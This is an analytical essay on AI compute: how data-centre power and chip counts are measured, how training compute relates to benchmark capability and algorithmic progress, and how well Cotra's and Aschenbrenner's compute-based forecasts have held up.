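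Even at a finished site, capacity is the most power the equipment could draw. Uptime Institute expects giant data centres to use 50 to 80 per cent of their capacity, depending on how much of the floor holds running equipment and how busy that equipment is. This percentage is separate from the 35 per cent in the gigawatt example, which measures arithmetic, because a chip waiting for data does no arithmetic but still draws power.

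### SpaceX's reported capacity

SpaceX is unusual in reporting its computing capacity to investors every quarter. Its report for the second quarter of 2026 uses "nameplate compute draw", which Live Trading News explains as the number of installed GPUs multiplied by the power each draws. This was 1.4 GW on 30 June 2026, up from 0.4 GW a year earlier, a figure that also appears in Fortune's *SpaceX revenue surges 92% to $7.8 billion, blowing past Wall Street expectations* (2026). Three months later it was 1.7 GW, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*.

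These "nameplate" figures are ratings, so they don't show how much electricity SpaceX used. Musk's chip counts help show whether they cover only the chips or also the servers around them. On 25 September he listed 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s at Colossus 2, in addition to the 230,000 chips at Colossus 1. Nvidia rates the GPUs in a GB200 at about 1,200 watts each and those in a GB300 at about 1,400. All the chips together would therefore draw about 0.9 GW, far below the 1.7 GW that SpaceX reported for 30 September. With servers and networking the total comes to about 1.6 GW, so SpaceX's measure must be close to IT power.

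Epoch AI's independent estimates add up to about 1.3 GW of IT power, close to SpaceX's figure for June. The total consists of 946 MW at Colossus 2, 340 MW at Colossus 1 and a small site in Atlanta. The gap is wider for Colossus 2 in September. By the same method, Musk's 550,000 chips there would need about 1.3 GW, 38 per cent more than Epoch AI's 946 MW.

Timing probably explains most of the gap. Epoch AI's estimate dates from June and implies about 440,000 chips, 110,000 fewer than Musk's count. The additional 110,000 chips would need around 0.27 GW, and SpaceX's company-wide capacity rose by 0.3 GW between the end of June and the end of September. Epoch AI's figure was therefore probably about right for June and out of date by late September, though the 6 November ranking still included it. No outsider has audited Musk's counts, but in this case they fit the company's accounts.

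### Measuring data centres from outside

To find sites, Epoch AI searches news reports, permit databases and satellite images for large buildings with cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Since the chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can use. Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size and its fans. It then calculates

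IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

where the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and its model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit listed the flow of cooling water, which converts to almost exactly the same figure.

Epoch AI often estimates a site's speed from its IT power. It guesses the type of chip from records of which companies own which chips, then divides the IT power by the power each chip needs. The site's speed in H100-equivalents is therefore often based on an estimate of its power. When Epoch AI knows the type and number of chips, it starts from those instead, which is more reliable.

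The method can fail badly when the analyst misidentifies the equipment. At Fairwater in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was impossible for a building of that size. Many Amazon buildings have no visible fans. Epoch AI therefore compares several sources where it can. For each building at Abilene, it had six estimates of facility power, from 139 to 190 MW, and chose 147 MW. It thinks its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 300 MW site from a 900 MW one, but not to say with confidence that New Carlisle has more power than Colossus 2.

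Incomplete coverage is a bigger weakness for totals. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2026 its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range from 30 to 79 per cent. Pilz and colleagues estimated that their dataset of over 500 systems covered 10 to 20 per cent of the total. They found that the speed of the leading AI supercomputer grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, doubling every nine months. (Their paper says that Colossus was over 50 times as fast as the leader of 2019, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It gives Summit's speed as 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which would make the ratio about six, so the exponent should be 18.) Summit belonged to a government laboratory, and growth was faster among company-owned systems. This may partly explain why Epoch AI's later series, which consists almost entirely of company sites, doubles every seven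 months.

The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics, has made its own count from satellite images. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026* tracked 93 large AI sites that companies were building or expanding, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The sites' capacity rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years, doubling at least every eight months. The agency expects 50 GW once they are complete, so about two-thirds of that was still to come. Epoch AI had put all AI data centres, large and small, at about 30 GW at the end of 2025. The two organisations counted independently from images, and both found that capacity is growing very fast.

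### From a site to a training run

A large data centre doesn't imply an equally large training run. Epoch AI treats buildings as one site if they are within roughly 10 km of each other and share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. SpaceX uses the name Colossus II for data centres in Tennessee and Mississippi, and describes them as part of a single "coherent" training cluster. A developer could also spread one run over distant sites. In 2025 Epoch AI outlined a 10 GW run across a dozen sites, though it expected companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

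A cluster owner's capacity also doesn't show how much compute its own laboratory has, because owners rent capacity to others. Anthropic, a rival of xAI, rents all of Colossus 1, about a fifth of the 1.7 GW that SpaceX reported. Google and the start-up Reflection AI have also signed leases. *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026) reports that most of SpaceX's $7.6 billion of AI revenue in the third quarter came from renting out capacity. Anthropic's own compute is hard to add up because it is spread across seven sites in Epoch AI's tables, with three different owners, and its share of the sites it uses alongside others is unknown.

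Laboratories divide their computing among training, experiments and serving users. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 on about 100,000 H100-equivalents, though its Colossus 1 cluster had 200,000 from February 2025. Epoch AI also estimated that most of the research and development computing that OpenAI paid for in 2024 went to experiments, and only a minority to the final training runs of the models it released. The gigawatt example assumed that every chip worked on one model for 90 days. If a company used only a quarter of those chips, the run would total about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the estimate for Grok 4.

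## Checking whether training compute still tracks capability

Even an exact FLOP total for a training run doesn't show how good the resulting model is. OpenAI chose in 2018 to count training compute because it expected the number to track the power of the best models. Researchers can test that expectation with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks used to score every model. The simplest test is to plot each model's score against its estimated compute. Scores do rise with compute, but newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and Epoch AI notes that general ability correlates strongly with release date as well as with compute. A fairer test compares models of about the same age, ideally a family that one developer trained by one method at several sizes. If a model's score is still far from the trend, something besides compute affected it.

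### Fits between compute and scores

Most benchmarks wear out within a few years, because models soon answer nearly everything correctly, so a long comparison needs a scale that spans many of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores that 179 models achieved on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and looked for the values that best reproduce the scores under

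score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 on this scale, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Training compute plays no part in the calculation, so any relation between the two is a finding and not an assumption.

Capability turns out to rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

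C = k ln F + b

Here F is the FLOP total, k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues measured k inside three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, because the members of a family share their data and methods. They got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, or 0.168 on average. At the average, ten times the compute adds 0.39 to a model's capability, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. To cover the whole distance with compute alone, a developer would need about 500 times as much. That multiple is about 200 with the largest k and about 6,000 with the smallest.

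The same paper converts capability into the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete. By its formula, ten times the compute makes those tasks about four times as long. The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* gives a similar estimate.

In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) fitted scores against training compute separately for two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, and MATH Level 5, a set of hard school competition problems. On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, scores rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, with much more scatter.

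Epoch AI published the data behind this fit, so anyone can compare models released at about the same time. The table lists the twelve models from April to July 2024 that have a compute estimate, leaving out one that was a fine-tuned copy of another.

| Model | Released (2024) | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | June | 4.3 × 10^23 | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | April | 7.2 × 10^23 | 30% |
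| Yi-1.5-34B | May | 7.3 × 10^23 | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May | 1.0 × 10^24 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | June | 1.3 × 10^24 | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | June | 2.1 × 10^24 | 35% |
| Qwen2-72B | June | 3.0 × 10^24 | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | April | 7.9 × 10^24 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July | 7.9 × 10^24 | 45% |
| GLM-4 | June | 1.2 × 10^25 | 36% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June | 1.8 × 10^25 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51% |

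A straight line through these points rises by about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, close to Denain's figure, but compute accounts for only about a third of the variation in scores. Much of the slope depends on Yi-1.5-34B, which scored far below the 25 per cent that guessing would give, probably because it mishandled the answer format. Without it, the slope drops to about 6 points. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 used 18 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V2 but scored the same. Within the Llama 3.1 family, scores rise with model size, from 25 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter version to 45 for the middle one and 51 for the largest. Single scores carry a standard error of up to four points, so the small gaps in the table mean little.

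The fits also leave out the models people argue about most. In the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, one of the index's creators attributed this to the scarcity of compute figures for closed models, especially recent ones. Denain had no estimate for OpenAI's o1 or for many other top scorers. If the link between compute and capability has weakened at the frontier, these plots are unlikely to show it.

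### Better algorithms

In Ho and colleagues' formula, capability can rise without more compute if b rises. Among the models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing that by k and taking the exponential gives e^(0.297/0.168), a factor of about 6, so each year a developer needed roughly a sixth of the compute to reach the same capability. They also calculated a factor of 9 for the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not those models were the most capable.

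| Family used to measure k | k | Yearly gain, most capable models | Yearly gain, best algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× (2–10) | 8× (6–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10) | 4× (3–6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50) | 30× (20–40) |
| All three | 0.168 | 6× (1–50) | 9× (3–40) |

A range of 1 to 50 includes everything from no progress to a 50-fold improvement every year. The range is wide because k is in the denominator of an exponent, so a small change in k greatly changes the result. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 slope but found no good reason to drop it. Their method also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, which they lacked the data to test.

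Earlier work found slower gains. A 2024 study by Ho and others found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of just under 3× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, compares this with two other estimates, of about 3× and 4× a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate of 16× to 60×. It fits its trend to the models that reached some level of capability with less compute than any model before them, and it includes post-training. This measures how fast others can reproduce an existing ability. They can learn from the leader's methods and even from its outputs, so a higher rate isn't surprising.

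Some apparent gains in efficiency depend on compute that the developer used to train another model. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the compute, according to a post that Epoch AI wrote with members of Google DeepMind's policy team. The 3 per cent excludes the teacher's own training, without which DistilBERT would have needed more compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimates for this reason.

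### Reasoning training

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, the first of what people now call reasoning models. These models write out their working before they answer, and reinforcement learning trains them to favour working that leads to correct results. In its high-effort setting, o1 scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond and 95 per cent on MATH Level 5, compared with 48 and 50 per cent for GPT-4o, probably the model it was built from. In their post, Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimate that the extra training probably used less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. By Denain's slopes, 10 per cent more pre-training compute would have added about half a percentage point on GPQA and 0.7 on MATH.

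Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses such a jump as a multiple of pre-training compute. It fits a curve to the pre-training compute and scores of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models, finds the compute at which the curve would reach o1's score, and divides that by GPT-4o's compute. The result is about 9 on GPQA. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, including two of Anthropic's, the central estimate is about 10, with a range from 1 to 100. So reasoning training, together with the longer answers it makes useful, raised scores about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. However, the curve is fitted to few data points, and OpenAI has never confirmed which model o1 came from.

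DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' parameters, is a cleaner case because the starting model is known. Its R1-Zero model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 10 per cent to 71 per cent over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

The gains are uneven. About one in ten of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and models barely improved on GeoBench, where they guess where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative fiction. Mathematics and programming gained most, and both are easy to train on because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* later found the same pattern. Progress sped up on three measures concentrated in those two fields, but not on WeirdML, a coding benchmark that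 gives models five attempts and no outside tools. How much a FLOP total understates a reasoning model's capability therefore depends on the task.

### Thinking longer

Once a model has had this training, its user can raise its scores further by letting it write more before it answers. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, scored 43 at its lowest effort setting, 52 at medium and 57 at its highest on the Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge work, coding and science (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra*). Its training compute was the same at every setting.

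Extra inference compute does little for a model without suitable training. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* reports that the original GPT-4 gained little from it. To separate the effects of reasoning training and longer thinking, Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, and assumed that the newer model was the older one plus reasoning training. Each effect accounted for roughly half of the gain. The effects multiply, so this means about 3× each in a tenfold total. Extended thinking also made answers 10 to 20 times as long, which takes more compute for every question.

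Tools also make models more capable without using any training compute. OpenAI's o3 did significantly better on tests with tools than without them, and Anthropic's Claude Code, which connects a Claude model to programming tools and files, is a much better coding assistant than the model alone.

### DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

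6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4 and less than a tenth of the total for Llama 3.1 405B. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, estimates that R1-0528, a reasoning model from the same line with about the same pre-training, had 100 to 200 times less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, one of the largest models.

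In its technical report, DeepSeek said that training took 2.79 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. It multiplied those hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.6 million. The hours are consistent with the FLOP total, since together they imply 33 per cent utilisation of the H100's 16-bit peak. DeepSeek said the $5.6 million covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments on design, algorithms and data. It also excludes the cost of staff, failed attempts and buying the chips.

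Investors paid little attention until late January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, its reasoning model built on V3. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Much of the coverage compared the $5.6 million for a single training run with American companies' entire research budgets, which ran to billions.

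Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions, and that the cost of DeepSeek's V3 roughly fit the existing trend of falling costs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* includes his guess that efficiency improves 4× a year among its estimates. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $1 billion on servers in total.

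V3 was less of a surprise than the market reaction suggests, because DeepSeek's efficiency was visible in Epoch AI's benchmark data months before the crash. DeepSeek's previous model, V2.5, used about a twelfth of GPT-4's training compute but scored 46 per cent on MATH Level 5 in September 2024, against GPT-4's 21 per cent. The episode did show that a company with far less compute than OpenAI could come close to OpenAI's best models. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* still described how DeepSeek did it as a matter of debate.

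### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5, each whole-numbered GPT used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone*, from the news site Transformer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI inferred this from indirect evidence because OpenAI has not published either total.

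GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as its extra compute predicted. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* estimates how much extra pre-training compute adds when methods hardly change, using eight Llama 3 models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months. GPT-4.5 had about 10 times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and its scores were on or above that trend line. On Ho and colleagues' scale, tenfold compute should add 0.39, and GPT-4.5 is 0.49 above GPT-4. But nearly two years separated the two models, and better algorithms, at 0.3 a year, should have added almost 0.6 more. Much of the field's progress had come from reasoning training, which GPT-4.5 lacked. GPT-5 had it and scored 0.56 above GPT-4.5 with less compute.

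Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's choice to cost and time. Until 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Reasoning methods then let them reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, the final run goes from $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training to $20 million and $2 million, about a ninth of the original cost. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 instead, but experiments on a larger model take more time and compute, and good training tasks were scarce. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had expected a GPT-5 since 2023.

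GPT-5 probably cost more to develop in total than GPT-4.5, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computing grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. As with DeepSeek-V3, the final training run was a small part of the total cost and a misleading guide to it. The blog post *GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* reports that investors reacted little to GPT-5, but many in Washington decided it was a failure and that AI would not improve much further. The post argues that GPT-5's stronger versions were the best models in their classes, which R1 was not when it alarmed the markets.

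GPT-5 was an extreme case of a wider pattern, in which the best-performing models were often not the ones trained with the most compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 5× a year, or more than 50× in total. Yet most of the models that led on performance, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Some developers trained much larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, but these didn't clearly beat the best competing models.

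### What a larger budget still buys

Reasoning training could improve models with little extra compute only while developers were using little compute for it. When reinforcement learning was about 1 per cent of the total, a company could triple it by adding only about 2 per cent to the total. Its compute then grew about tenfold every three to five months, a pace at which it would grow from 1 per cent of pre-training compute to match it in roughly six to ten months. After that, tripling it means roughly doubling the whole compute budget. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* projected that its growth would then slow to about 4× a year, in line with training compute as a whole. Compute would then limit reasoning training as it had limited pre-training, although counting it may get harder. One commenter on the post about task length argued that reinforcement learning achieves much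 lower utilisation than pre-training, so a FLOP total would understate how much chip time went into it.

Better algorithms don't cancel the advantage of more compute, since the developer with more compute can use them too. In the formula of Ho and colleagues, a rise in b lifts every model equally. Two developers with the same methods and a hundredfold difference in compute stay 0.77 apart as those methods improve, which is about three-quarters of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

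The advantage of more compute may even grow. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without various improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. The improvements to the Transformer since 2017 that they tested saved less than 10× in total. But the Transformer's lead over the LSTM, the kind of network it replaced, widened with scale, from 7.9× at a modest level of performance to 29× at a higher one, and to about 77× when they extrapolated to 2017 training budgets. The move to the Transformer and Chinchilla's rule for balancing model size and training text made up 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360× they could account for by 2023. Both save more at larger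 scale, so a group with a small budget would have gained less than 100×.

The largest models tested had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 rest on a very long extrapolation. If those figures are even roughly right, the big yearly efficiency gains apply to companies that were also spending more each year, and progress was much slower for a university group with a fixed cluster.

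Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI would go back to larger runs, and that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. The evidence so far fits that prediction. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called GPT-6 Astra its first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. (In the same article, Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gives the figure as 100,000 server racks, which would be 7.2 million chips at 72 per rack.) OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning. The run's length and utilisation are unknown, but 100,000 GB200 chips running for 90 days at 35 per cent utilisation would perform about 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP, somewhat more than the 3 to 6 × 10^26 that the LessWrong comparison implies for GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*,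 Astra led Epoch's capability index in September 2026 with 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, though Fable still did better on software engineering.

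## Forecasting AI by counting orders of magnitude

Capability has risen roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so some forecasters predict when future AI systems will arrive by counting orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They extrapolate the compute of the largest training runs and count gains from better algorithms as extra FLOP. They then compare the total, called effective compute, with an estimate of what some ability requires or with the gap between two past models. Orders of magnitude add, so if compute grows 3.2-fold in a year (half an order of magnitude) and algorithms become 3.2 times more efficient, effective compute grows by one order of magnitude.

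Ajeya Cotra used this method in 2020 with the human brain as her yardstick, and Leopold Aschenbrenner used it in 2024 with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as his. Enough time has passed to check many of their predictions.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published her *Draft report on AI timelines* in September 2020. She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows how much compute that takes. Cotra reasoned that the brain proves general intelligence is possible, so the compute that went into producing it should be a guide. Epoch AI's 2022 summary of her report lists six ways to count that compute. For each, the table shows the median compute requirement she derived, assuming 2020 algorithms, and the weight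 she gave it.

| Anchor | What it rests on | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network trained on brief tasks | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network, longer tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
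| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network, very long tasks | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

Cotra put most of her weight on the three neural network anchors. For these, she assumed a model that does as much calculation as the brain while taking in the same amount of data, and used scaling laws to estimate how many training examples it would need. The length of each example, which she called the effective horizon, is how much data the model must process before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. That may be a second's worth for guessing the next word and months' worth for learning to run a project. She considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years, and called their length her largest uncertainty.

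She then projected what a developer could buy. She assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that spending on a single run would grow until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP. Her starting point was 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020. By 2050 the price would have halved twelve times, a factor of about 4,000, and 1 per cent of US GDP would be around $500 billion. One run could then use

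(10^17 × 4,000) FLOP per dollar × $500 billion ≈ 2 × 10^32 FLOP

Better algorithms would contribute another factor of about 4,000, for an effective total of 8 × 10^35, ignoring the cap Cotra placed on algorithmic gains. This total falls between the medium- and long-horizon anchors, which is consistent with her median date of around 2050. She gave transformative AI an 8 per cent chance of arriving before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100, and warned that her estimates were "very much in flux".

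In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her estimate of the chance of transformative AI to 15 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2050. One reason was that a dollar in 2020 bought almost ten times as much compute as she had assumed. Her main reason was that she no longer thought a model would need to do nearly everything a remote worker does. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers could develop the remaining capabilities.

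### One wrong input

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes the 2050 date mostly to an underestimate of algorithmic progress. It draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared such forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Cotra, and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6× a year. It actually grew 10.7× a year, combining 3.6× growth in physical compute with 3.0× from algorithms. Their forecasts for spending and prices were close, but they had expected only about 1.3× from algorithms.

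Training GPT-3 in 2020 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 11 orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon anchor. Effective compute growing 3.6× a year would cover that distance in about 20 years, reaching the anchor in 2040, while growth of 10.7× a year would take less than 11 years and reach it in 2031. Cotra's own median was later than 2040 partly because she expected growth to slow. At the faster rate, raising or lowering the requirement by one order of magnitude moves the date by only a year.

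Cotra took her algorithmic rate mainly from OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, which found that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she thought a broad goal would be harder to optimise for than a well-defined benchmark. Later research found that the apparent speed of progress differs by as much as tenfold between tasks, and is fastest on hard ones where researchers haven't yet found the easy gains. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist noted this at the time, although his main complaint was that the whole forecast depended on Moore's law.

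When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, it gave 2030 as the date for AGI, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion. That agreement doesn't test the forecast, though, and nobody can check the compute requirement until someone builds such a system. So far the evidence counts against only the lifetime anchor, which has the lowest compute requirement. GPT-3's training total, grown at 10.7× a year for six years, comes to about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, fifty times that anchor's median, but AI has not caused a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

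Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, defended the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If the method is meant to give a range, missing the date by twenty years matters less than whether the range was right. The range looks too confident at the early end, since Cotra gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates that many forecasters now consider the most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had identified one reason. Cotra's model used single values for how fast prices fall and algorithms improve, so its final answer left out the uncertainty about those rates.

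### Aschenbrenner's sum

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He dropped the brain and measured from existing models. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his predictions, sets out the sum. Training compute adds half an order of magnitude a year and better algorithms add another half. From GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, to the end of 2027 is a little over five years, so

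(0.5 + 0.5) × 5 years ≈ 5 orders of magnitude

or a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute. Aschenbrenner argued that this would bring another jump in ability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. On top of it he expected "unhobbling", his name for techniques that let a model use abilities it already has, such as training on human feedback, prompting it to reason in steps, and connecting it to tools. These gains come in irregular jumps, and he did not express them in FLOP.

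The two jumps are similar in total size but differ in composition. At about 100-fold per version, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 included about four orders of magnitude of physical compute, and three and a half years of algorithmic progress at Aschenbrenner's rate would add nearly two more. The jump he forecast includes only about 2.5 orders of magnitude of physical compute, so it depends much more on algorithmic progress, which is harder to measure.

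### His cluster table

In the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner projected the size of the largest training cluster using the same growth rate of half an order of magnitude a year. He started from GPT-4's 25,000 A100s, which he counted as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and assumed 1 kW of power for each H100-equivalent. The last column adds the site with the most computing capacity in Epoch AI's estimates.

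| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Largest site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | Colossus 1: 100,000 and 139 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | Colossus 2: 1.1 million and 946 MW |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | – |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | – |

The cluster in the last row would use more than 20 per cent of current US electricity production. Its estimated cost assumes that chips get cheaper. He put an H100 at about $25,000 and the chips at about half the cost of a cluster, so 100 million H100-equivalents would cost $5 trillion at 2024 prices. If the compute that a dollar buys grows by 35 per cent a year, as he assumed, the cost in 2030 would be about $800 billion, close to his round figure of $1 trillion. He didn't think AGI would need a cluster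 that large, and guessed that one costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough.

The 2024 and 2026 rows of Aschenbrenner's forecast almost exactly matched the chip counts and power of actual sites, but he was projecting the size of training clusters. xAI used about 100,000 H100-equivalents for Grok 4. GPT-6 Astra used about 100,000 GPUs, which would equal 250,000 H100-equivalents if they were GB200s, a quarter of the figure in his 2026 row.

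The power column will probably prove less accurate than the chip column, because he held power per H100-equivalent constant and chips are becoming more efficient. If the single-site record keeps growing from Colossus 2 at its recent pace of 3.3 times a year in H100-equivalents and 2.3 times a year in power, the largest site in mid-2030 will have about 130 million H100-equivalents, more than he forecast, and need around 27 GW.

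### Training compute and capability since GPT-4

A fair check of training compute forecasts starts from GPT-4, released in March 2023 and trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and compares later models by release date. The estimate for Grok 3, xAI's early 2025 model, comes from *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an Epoch AI newsletter.

| Model | Released | On Aschenbrenner's trend | Estimated |
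|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 3 to 6 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 2.9 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 7 × 10^26, if 100,000 GB200s ran for 90 days |

The largest training runs of 2025 were above Aschenbrenner's trend. Astra may be below it, but OpenAI has published too little to tell. His trend of half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2×, is slower than the 5× a year that Epoch AI measures for frontier language models, so compute could grow more slowly than Epoch AI's rate and still keep up with his trend. The trend describes only the largest runs, and some flagship models, such as GPT-5, are not among them.

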